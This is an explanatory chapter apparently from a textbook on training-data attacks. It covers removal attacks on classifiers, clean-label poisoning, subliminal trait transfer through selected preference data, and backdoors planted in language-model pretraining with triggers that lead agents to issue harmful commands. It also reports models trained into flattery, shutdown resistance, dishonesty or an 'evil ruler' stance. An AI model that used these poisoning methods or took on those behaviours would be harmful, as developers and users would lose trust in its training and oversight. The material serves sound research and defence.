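The simplest version of the attack removes the examples closest to the target whose labels differ from the one the attacker wants. In the experiments, the attacker could remove at most √n of n examples, which is 5% of 400 examples and 1% of 10,000.

Suppose there are 16 training examples at positions 1 to 16 on a line, eight from class A and eight from class B. The attacker can remove up to four of them. The target, marked with an asterisk, is at 7.4 and belongs to class A.

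```
Before:  A A A A A A A*A B B B B B B B B
After:   A A A A A . .*. B B B B B B B B
```

The classifier takes a majority vote among the three nearest examples. Before the attack these are at 7, 8 and 6, all in class A. If the attacker removes the examples at 7 and 8, the nearest three are at 6, 9 and 5, and A still wins. If the attacker also removes the one at 6, the nearest three are at 9, 5 and 10, and the classifier assigns the target to class B. A target at position 3 would be safe, because most of its nearest neighbours would still be in class A after any four removals.

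The attack moves the boundary between the classes from 8.5 to 7, so every input between these points changes its label. This is a large share of the inputs in such a small example, but the share shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10,000 evenly spaced examples, 100 removals move the boundary by 50 positions and change the labels of 0.5% of inputs.

Barash and colleagues also tried two methods that need a model to experiment on. The greedy method retrains the model without each example in turn, removes the one whose absence hurts the target most, and repeats. The genetic method starts with random sets of examples to remove, then repeatedly recombines and mutates the most damaging sets. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker knew the exact learner and used the genetic method (middle column), and when the attacker did not know the learner and removed nearest neighbours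 (last column).

| Data | Learner | Learner known | Learner unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in a plane | Neural network | 88% | 65% |
| | Support vector machine | 87% | 48% |
| | Decision tree | 85% | 90% |
| | Naive Bayes | 58% | 17% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | Neural network | 100% | 45% |
| | Naive Bayes | 100% | 80% |
| Handwritten digits, 3 classes | Neural network | 100% | 69% |
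| Film reviews | Convolutional network | 80% | – |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | ResNet-18 | – | 25% |
| | MobileNetV2 | – | 15% |
| | VGG11 | – | 14% |

Knowing the learning algorithm usually helps the attacker a great deal, though for decision trees the simple method did slightly better than the search. The attack was much weaker on photographs, but it still averaged 14.5% on MobileNetV2 and VGG11, compared with 8.5% for the same two networks in a published benchmark of poisoning attacks. Some of the lower rates may be partly luck, because D'Amour and colleagues found that retraining alone can change a network's answers.

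Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments. A held-out set drawn before the attack would not reveal it, because very few held-out examples lie in the affected region. Data cleaning also fails, because cleaning tools search for altered, mislabelled or unusual examples, and everything left in the training set is genuine. A developer can notice that examples are missing by knowing how many records there should be or by keeping an untouched copy. Otherwise, the developer has to make the model depend less on any few examples, for instance by training several models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

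### How few images a prediction depends on

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal changes a network's prediction. They worked with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Retraining the network on every possible subset is out of the question, so they built a formula for each test image that predicts the result of training on any subset S′:

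margin ≈ θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all training images i in S′

The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a mistake. To find the weights θᵢ, the researchers trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the images, and fitted a regression to the margins. For new random subsets, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. For deliberate removals, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96.

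Because the formula is a sum, the most damaging k images to remove are those with the largest weights. These tend to be similar-looking images of the same class, like the neighbours that Barash and colleagues removed. Ilyas and colleagues retrained without the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and added 20% to that number to be safe. They did this for 300 random test images, and for over 90% of them, further retraining confirmed that the model misclassified the image after the removals.

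Removing fewer than 40 training images, or 0.08% of the training set, was enough to flip the model's prediction for a fifth of the test images. For about half of the test images, it took about 200 to 250 removals. The √n budget used in the omission experiments would allow 223 removals here, so an attacker could flip close to half of the predictions, one at a time. False labels are more effective than removals, since mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was enough to flip half of the predictions.

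These counts are upper limits, since a better search might find smaller sets. The best of the older search methods needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions, which would have made the same network look about 15 times as robust. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that methods that score examples separately and add up the scores ignore how examples interact. If two nearly identical photographs support a prediction, removing only one may change little. Their method scores a whole set by how much removing it increases uncertainty about the prediction.

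To use datamodels, an attacker would need the full training set, the training procedure and a lot of computing power. A machine with eight A100 processors can train about 40,000 of these small networks a day, so 300,000 take about a week. However, the attacker can reuse the same networks for every target.

### Conclusions that a few observations can reverse

The same question applies to the conclusions of statistical studies, such as whether a policy raises incomes. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed a way to find the small share of a sample whose removal changes a result most. Trying every set of 4 observations out of 400 would take over a billion analyses, or more than 33 years at one second each. Their shortcut gives each observation a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as that weight falls. It then drops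 the observations with the largest effect in the chosen direction. Rerunning the analysis once without them gives the actual change, so a reversal found this way is real, but the method may miss another set whose removal would change the result more.

In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing a single observation out of 16,500 reversed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of the Medicaid health programme in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of the effect on certain health outcomes. Other results were much more robust, and some held after 5% or 10% of the sample was removed.

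Removing a small fraction of the data can reverse a conclusion even when the sample is large and the standard error is small. Suppose a million measurements follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and have an average of 0.02. The standard error is 0.001, so the average is 20 standard errors above zero and clearly positive by the usual tests. The largest 1% of the measurements have a mean about 2.67 above the overall average, so removing them lowers that average by about 0.027, to −0.007. More data would shrink the standard error but would not prevent the reversal, because the sensitivity depends on the size of the effect relative to the spread of the data. The reversal does not require gross outliers or a wrong model, since the example has neither.

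A fragile result may still be correct, since losing a random 1% of the million measurements would hardly affect it. Broderick and colleagues suggest keeping such results but treating them as less likely to hold in a somewhat different population, because real samples often miss people for non-random reasons.

### Selecting data for language models

The attacks described so far are meant to cause one wrong answer or one reversed conclusion, but selection can also change a language model's general behaviour. Work on this grew out of subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and coworkers discovered and named in 2025. They gave a teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) to love owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model, continuing its training on a small dataset of only these numbers. The student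 became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

The teacher in this experiment generates the training data, so the experiment is not an attack by selection. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that choosing among existing examples can have a similar effect. Its method, logit-linear selection, works on preference data, where each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Training makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones.

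The attacker writes a system prompt s that describes the desired behaviour and gives each example the score

[log Pr(r⁺ | p, s) − log Pr(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log Pr(r⁺ | p) − log Pr(r⁻ | p)]

Here Pr is the probability that a selector model assigns to a response, with or without the system prompt. If r⁺ is twice as likely as r⁻ without the system prompt and three times as likely with it, the score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. According to Stanford's reading-group slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026), the method then adjusts the scores for response length, drops examples with negative scores and keeps a fixed share of the highest-scoring ones. The student trains on these examples without the system prompt.

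### Why many weak correlations add up

To explain the effect, Aden-Ali and colleagues start from an imaginary table with a row for every possible system prompt s and a column for every possible pair of prompt p and response r. Each entry is log Pr(r | p, s). The low-rank hypothesis is that there are vectors φ(s) for the rows and ψ(p, r) for the columns, with roughly 10,000 entries each, such that

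log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

In lecture notes with the same title as the paper, Syla and Li (2026) report that tests on a range of modern models support this. The approximation improves steadily as the vectors get longer, and the pattern is absent in untrained models.

If the hypothesis holds, adding a system prompt s corresponds to moving in the direction v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is the empty system prompt. An example's score is then approximately the inner product of v with ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻). Syla and Li also assume that fine-tuning mostly moves φ(∅) and leaves the ψ vectors nearly unchanged. Training therefore pushes the model in the direction of the sum of the examples' difference vectors.

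A calculation with idealized data shows how closely the sum can align with v. Suppose 250,000 examples have difference vectors of equal length and random direction in 10,000 dimensions. A typical vector has a correlation with v (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 0.01 in one direction or the other, far too weak for anyone to notice by reading the example. If the attacker keeps the 25,000 examples with the highest scores, their correlations average about 0.018. The parts along v add up while the other parts largely cancel, so the sum has a correlation of about 0.94 with v, compared with about 0.01 for 25,000 examples picked at random.

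The method should work less well on ordinary fine-tuning data, which has one response per prompt. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain that these datasets are less varied and that their vectors also point towards some other behaviour. If every vector in the calculation also had a correlation of 0.1 with one shared direction, their sum would point mostly in that direction, and its correlation with v would fall to about 0.17. Taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt probably removes much of what the examples share.

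In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026), Shetty, one of the paper's authors, states an informal theorem. If the linear structure above holds and the selector is similar to the model that will be trained, training on the selected examples shifts the model's preferences in a way that correlates with the effect of the system prompt. The theorem does not establish how common the behaviour becomes. It is also unclear whether low rank is the real explanation, which the Stanford group lists as a question for discussion.

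### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

The experiments used Tulu 2.5, a standard collection of preference data for training helpful assistants, with OLMo2-7B-Instruct as the selector. According to Shetty, the researchers kept the top tenth of the examples, removed any directly related to the desired behaviour, and fine-tuned several models on those that remained.

In one test, the system prompt described a love of some animal and an urge to mention it everywhere. The researchers removed every example that named the animal and counted how often the animal appeared in 100 answers to each of ten general questions. One model, asked about personal budgeting, compared large unexpected bills to an elephant that tramples the garden. In another test, the system prompt required answers in a particular language, and the researchers kept only English examples. The abstract of *Subliminal Effects in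 Your Data* reports that models trained on such subsets answered in a language absent from the dataset.

The third system prompt described an evil ruler who wants to subjugate humanity. When asked how it would deal with challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom, a fine-tuned model recommended punishing dissent harshly and rewriting public narratives. The question is rather leading, so a comparison with other models is better evidence than this example.

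In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, once for flattery and once for a wish to harm people. They then trained that model and four unrelated ones, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than the original models or models trained on random pairs. An attacker therefore does not need access to the victim's model, which fits the assumption that different language models have similar ψ vectors.

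Selection can instil a preference even when the data are number sequences from a model without that preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a neutral model write five continuations for each list of numbers. A copy of the same model, given a system prompt to love cats, lions or pandas, then picked the best and worst continuations using a score like the one above. Preference training on these choices raised the model's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and training with the labels swapped lowered it by 7.9. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sequences alone changed it by less than one point, as the argument about preference data would suggest, though it also used a third as many examples. The effect was weakest for pandas, and the researchers struggled to get consistent results across animals.

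### Where the effect is weak

Subliminal learning from a teacher's number sequences depends much more on the choice of models. According to the Stanford slides, Cloud and coworkers found that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed traits to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists the models in which earlier studies found the effect, including GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Hu and colleagues saw very little of it in two Llama 3 models.

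LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect is probably not just an artefact of LoRA, because full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait with the right learning rate and much more data. But training details clearly matter. Hu and colleagues got the Llama models to pick up the trait by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or by training only the table of vectors that represents the model's vocabulary. They could also recover the trait from datasets that had not changed the student. If a dataset has no effect on one model, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is harmless for another.

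### When the receiver knows the selection rule

Selected data can still be informative to someone who knows how it was selected. Suppose a seller measures a product's quality ten times, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and reports only the highest result. A buyer who mistakes this for a single random measurement overestimates the quality by 1.54 on average. Knowing the rule, the buyer can subtract 1.54, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a random measurement. Heckman's correction for the wages of working women similarly adjusts for how the sample was selected.

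Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) show in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selection can help or harm an informed receiver, depending on the distribution of the measurement errors. It helps when the errors are normal, because the highest of several measurements varies less than a single one. If the errors are exponential with standard deviation 1, the highest of ten measurements has a standard deviation of 1.24, and even an informed receiver would prefer a random measurement.

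The correction also depends on knowing how many measurements the seller left out. If the seller took 100 measurements and the buyer assumes ten, the corrected estimate is still too high by 0.97 on average, and the buyer cannot detect this from the single number reported. A developer facing an omission attack is worse off, because they usually know neither the attacker's target nor how many examples are missing.

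## Attacks that add examples to the training data

An attacker who can add training examples has more options than one who can only remove them, because added data can go wherever it helps the attack, including regions where the developer has none. Adding is also often easier than deleting, because many developers train on web pages, reported spam and other material from strangers. Researchers use the term "poisoning" for any tampering with training data that aims to change what the trained model does.

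False labels are the most obvious form of poisoning, but someone who checks the labels can catch them. In a clean-label attack, every added example has its correct label, so the attacker is again choosing a covariate shift.

### What correctly labelled additions can do

*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who knows the true rule, the training set and one test input, and who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. The paper assumes the realizable case. An input is attackable if some set of additions makes the learner misclassify it, and the attackable rate is the probability that a random input is attackable. This rate is never below the ordinary error, since the attacker can add nothing.

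Such an attacker cannot do much damage overall. With enough natural examples, every rule in the class that fits them all has a low error, and correctly labelled additions only eliminate some of these rules. But the additions influence which of the remaining rules the learner picks, and so which few inputs it gets wrong.

Suppose inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each rule in the class labels one interval 1 and everything else 0. The true interval is empty, so every correct label is 0, and the training examples are at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, which leaves ten gaps of equal length. A learner that predicts 1 on the longest interval that fits the data has to pick one of these gaps, so its error is 10% if the inputs are evenly spread. To make it misclassify 0.37, the attacker adds an example, correctly labelled 0, to the middle of each of the other nine gaps. The gap from 0.3 to 0.4 is now the longest,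 so the learner labels it 1. The learner's overall error is still 10%, but the attacker could have done this to any input outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%. More natural data would lower the error but leave the attackable rate at 100%.

Another learner for the same class predicts 1 on the shortest interval that contains all the examples labelled 1, or nowhere if there are none. This interval always lies inside the true one. Adding correctly labelled examples can only extend it towards the true interval, which never creates mistakes, so the attackable rate equals the ordinary error. Both learners fit their training data perfectly and differ only in how they label points outside it.

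The cautious approach works for any class of rules that meets two conditions. The overlap of any two rules' positive regions must also be the positive region of a rule in the class, as with upright rectangles in a plane. The class must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For intervals this number is 2, and Blum and colleagues' bound implies that about 10,800 examples are enough to keep the attackable rate below 1% with 95% probability. Unions of a limited number of intervals are also robustly learnable.

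Linear rules, which separate the classes with a straight line or a flat plane, are not robustly learnable in two or more dimensions. The proof is easiest to picture on the surface of a ball, where a flat boundary cuts out a circle. Suppose all natural inputs lie on this circle, and the true rule labels the circle and the cap inside it 1 and the rest of the surface 0. The attacker picks a target on the circle, draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at the target, and adds many examples from the second circle, correctly labelled 0. The data would look the same if the natural inputs lay on the second circle, the true rule labelled that circle and its cap 0 and everything else 1, and the attacker had added the first circle. The target's label would then be 0 instead of 1. No learner can distinguish the two cases, so every learner gets the target wrong half the time,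 however many natural examples it has.

This construction puts every natural input on the boundary. If all inputs are at least a minimum distance from the boundary, linear rules become robustly learnable, but the number of examples required can grow exponentially with the number of features. In one construction by Blum and colleagues, reaching an attackable rate of 1% takes more than 4.6 million examples with 2,049 features and more than 41 trillion with 4,097. Support vector machines, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, can need exponentially many examples even if the attacker adds only one.

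Limiting the attacker to at most t added examples makes every class with a finite VC dimension robustly learnable, from a sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to t. Replacing examples is more powerful than adding them. Blum and colleagues cite earlier proofs that an attacker who replaces about √m of m training examples with other correctly labelled ones can raise the probability of a mistake on a given input from any non-negligible level to nearly 1.

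### One altered photograph

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration on neural networks in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. The attacker added one photograph to the training data, for instance of a dog, with changes too small for people to notice. The photograph was correctly labelled "dog", but its features inside the network nearly matched those of a particular photograph of a fish. Retraining moved the decision boundary to put the altered photograph on the dog side, so the network classified the fish as a dog too.

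The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. The retrained network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, while its accuracy on other photographs fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. The last layer is a linear classifier with 2,048 features and had 1,801 training examples, so it could fit almost any set of labels. Shafahi and colleagues note that a perfect success rate is not possible in general. When they retrained all the layers of a smaller network, one altered image no longer moved the decision boundary, because the earlier layers learned to separate it from the target. With about 50 altered images, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

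### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

Language models get most of their training in a stage called pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. The next token serves as the label, so there is no separate label to check.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs that much. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of average length for these experiments. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a chosen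 phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. Here the misbehaviour was producing gibberish.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were all of the two smaller sizes and trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, even though at the standard ratio those 250 made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

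Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and for one that makes a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The choice of trigger probably matters as well, because if the clean text never contains the trigger, the attacker supplies all the training data for inputs that contain it, however much clean text the developer adds.

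Anthropic says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer, and checked whether a trigger made the agents issue a harmful command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and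 93% for one with 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the share was 10.5% for the largest model. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests.

These attacks used far more than 250 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. The constant count of 250 therefore applies to a simple behaviour measured straight after pretraining, and a complex behaviour that has to survive later training seems to need many more documents. For attacks that instead aim to make a model worse at everything, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses the damage as a function of the share of corrupted text.

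### Harmless examples with unexpected effects

Added data can also change a model's behaviour when the input contains no trigger. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. A careful reviewer could have rejected that data, because the code was faulty.

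In December 2025, Betley and coworkers reported similar effects from harmless data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century, even on subjects other than birds. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The training examples fit both the rule "use old names for birds" and the rule "answer like someone from the 19th century", which differ only on questions that the training data leave out. Checking the examples one at a time would not help, since each old name is harmless.

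Sometimes the added examples affect a model's behaviour only later. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which models trained on documents about a character acted like that character when given a cue to its identity. The paper's own experiments show that training on documents can cause later fine-tuning for one behaviour to bring out another.

Added training data can also harm a model by accident. According to Ye and colleagues, a dataset of business skills used in training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered after deployment.

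To collect more cases for testing theories about such effects, Ye and colleagues ran an automated search for small datasets that look ordinary but give a model trained on them one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. They found 6,575, most with about 150 examples. One contained everyday questions and answers, and a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested.

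The researchers then asked machine-learning experts to read some of the datasets and guess which of eight behaviours each one produced. The experts named a behaviour that the dataset did produce in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have done so in 50%, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets in the test produced. When only the intended behaviour counted, the experts were right in 21% of trials and GPT-5.6 in 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

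The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The datasets with the most surprising effects were also the least likely to work on every model. Of the datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors guessed, 53% worked on every model, compared with 84% of those whose effect all three guessed.

### What curation removes

Developers filter web text before training on it, mainly to improve its quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much planted text would pass these filters if an attacker posted it in the comment sections of web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted the comments into stored copies of pages and ran these copies through the tools used to build Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text.

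Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for format, language and quality. About 4% of the comments that an attacker managed to post would therefore survive both steps. Because so few pages have comment sections, a planted comment would survive on only 0.13% of all pages, which is still about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%).

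The filters discard most of this text, but rarely because it is poisoned. They passed 7.2% of ordinary comments, not much more than the share of planted ones. The estimate covers one set of filters, and it may be too high for sites that block automated posting.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a training set. However, their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may not be enough. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In one test, this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

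Text that survives may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from comments praising one company over a competitor. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, these comments raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 after fine-tuning on clean conversations. Smaller models kept more of the bias. By contrast, the agent backdoors of Hu, Hu and colleagues were strongest in the largest model. One possible reason for the difference is that clean conversations often affect how a model answers general questions, but rarely include a backdoor's trigger.

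Developers also select fine-tuning data, often with a program that scores each example for quality and keeps the best. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,900 ordinary ones. When the examples were openly harmful, discarding the lowest-scoring 30% of the mixture removed 94 of them. But when the researchers optimized the examples to score well, at least 91 remained even after the program discarded 90% of the mixture.

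The table shows how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers to dangerous requests were, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data, unfiltered | Clean data, 90% discarded | Optimized examples added, unfiltered | Optimized examples added, 90% discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 1.13 | 2.25 | 1.65 | 2.55 | 3.30 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 1.28 | 2.74 | 1.73 | 3.94 | 4.01 |
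| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1.69 | 2.20 | 1.69 | 3.42 | 3.43 |

Fine-tuning on clean data alone made all three models less safe, so the effect of poisoning is the difference between fine-tuning on poisoned data and on clean data with the same filtering. For Llama 2, this difference is 0.30 points without filtering and 1.65 with the strictest filtering. Because the filter discarded mostly clean examples, the poisoned share of the data rose from 5% to about 45%. These poisoned examples were optimized from openly harmful text. Examples optimized from harmless text passed the filter almost as often but did less damage. After the strictest filtering, they raised the score by about 0.6 points for the two Llama models and not at all for Qwen.

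## Filtering by the builders of a dataset

Filtering changes the training distribution even without an attacker. Suppose the developer of the scanner model discards blurry scans, which removes half of the portable scans and none of the fixed-machine ones. The portable share of the data falls from 2% to about 1%, and the density ratio for portable scans at the new hospital rises from 20 to about 40. If the model's error rate on each type of scan stays the same, the held-out error still falls from 1.58% to 1.29%, because the held-out set also has a smaller share of portable scans.

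In general, if a filter keeps an input x with probability k(x) and keeps a share K of the data overall, then

new p(x) = p(x) × k(x)/K

new w(x) = w(x) × K/k(x)

A filter therefore makes some region of inputs rarer in training and the rest more common, which can both help and harm the model. It helps if the model would otherwise learn a misleading regularity from that region. It does harm if inputs from the region occur in Q and the model can't learn to handle them from the remaining data.

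### How AFLite works

In adversarial filtering, dataset builders remove the examples that a helper model finds easy, in the hope of eliminating shortcuts. The best-known algorithm is AFLite, which Sakaguchi and coworkers introduced. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several datasets, including SNLI, a collection of 550,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model RoBERTa picked the right label 72% of the time from the second sentence alone, compared with about a third for guessing. The wording of the second sentence evidently reveals many of the answers.

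AFLite removes such examples without anyone having to identify the clues. The numbers below are for the strictest filtering of SNLI.

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data and set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn every other example into a fixed list of numbers, its features.
2. Split the examples at random 64 times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the features of 50,000 examples and let it predict the labels of the rest.
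3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 75%.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining examples, and stop when fewer than 10,000 reach the threshold.

The repetition matters because removing every easily predicted example at once can create a new shortcut. Suppose 1,000 second sentences contain the word "not", and 800 of these pairs are contradictions. A classifier that sees only this word predicts "contradiction" every time, so the 800 contradictions get a perfect score. Removing all of them at once would leave only the 200 other pairs, and "not" would then always indicate that a pair is not a contradiction. If the algorithm instead removes 200 at a time and retrains the classifiers, it stops after three rounds, when 200 contradictions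 and 200 other pairs remain and the word no longer predicts anything.

The score compares predictions with labels, so the selection depends on y as well as x. If every input has exactly one right answer, the result is still covariate shift. But if some labels are wrong, the filter tends to keep those examples, because a wrong label is hard to predict.

### Gains on unfamiliar tests and losses on familiar ones

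Le Bras and colleagues used a milder version of the filter, which kept 182,000 examples, to test how training on filtered data affects performance on other data. One of their test sets, HANS, contains sentence pairs in which the second sentence is made up of words from the first. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the judge was thanked by the lawyer". The HANS rows in the table cover only pairs where the second sentence does not follow, which a model that relies on shared words gets wrong. The other rows come from two other test sets.

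| Test | All 550,000 examples | Random 182,000 | AFLite's 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, words rearranged | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, unbroken string of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, complete clause | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| World knowledge and common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Understanding of meaning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Spelling mistakes | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

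Filtering with AFLite helped a great deal on HANS, which tests for the kind of shortcut that AFLite is meant to remove, although the results for complete clauses varied widely between training runs. On the other tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as models trained on the full data.

Filtering ImageNet with AFLite made an image classifier less accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. The classifier was right 20.6% of the time when trained on all of ImageNet, 10.4% when trained on the 40% that AFLite kept, and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%. AFLite therefore chose better examples than random selection did, but the gain was much smaller than the loss from discarding 60% of the data. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that discarding data does less harm in language tasks because RoBERTa has already learned from large amounts of other text.

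In the paper, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when both the training and test examples were filtered. The drop therefore does not measure the effect of filtering only the training data. Human accuracy fell too, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the removed examples were probably just easy.

Other experiments give a better idea of how much accuracy filtering loses on familiar inputs. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which one of two words or names must fill a blank. The third selected by AFLite gave 76.8% accuracy on WinoGrande's own validation examples, compared with 79.7% for the full data and 73.3% for a random third. On a separate test of the same skill, AFLite's third did slightly better than the full data (86.6% against 86.0%). The loss might be larger on natural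 data, because WinoGrande's builders had already filtered the validation examples with AFLite.

The same study found a better way to choose examples. During training, the researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to each correct label, and kept the third of the examples for which it fluctuated most. A model trained on these examples scored 78.7% on WinoGrande and 87.6% on the separate test. When the researchers kept less than a quarter of the data, and only the most fluctuating examples, training failed, but replacing some of them with easy examples fixed it. Many of the examples that the model consistently got wrong had incorrect labels.

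Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, measured the loss of accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set with a different filter, which removes examples whose words, length or other simple features are too closely associated with one label. They also added machine-written examples that passed the filter, so the training set grew to over 900,000 pairs. The accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 90.5% to 88.1% on the ordinary test, but rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on a harder test that excludes pairs whose label can be guessed from the second sentence alone. A shortage of data cannot explain the loss, since the training set had grown. Accuracy probably fell because the shortcuts help on the ordinary test. Adding the new examples without removing any old ones avoided the loss (90.7%) but gave a smaller gain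 on the harder test (81.8%).

*Fighting Bias with Bias* (2023) raises a further objection, that subtle shortcuts survive the filtering and become harder to find. It proposes training mostly on examples that contain the shortcuts and testing on examples that contradict them, so that any reliance on shortcuts shows up in the score.

### Unfair tests

Researchers also use adversarial filtering to make test sets harder, which changes Q instead of P. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On a test of only the questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good.

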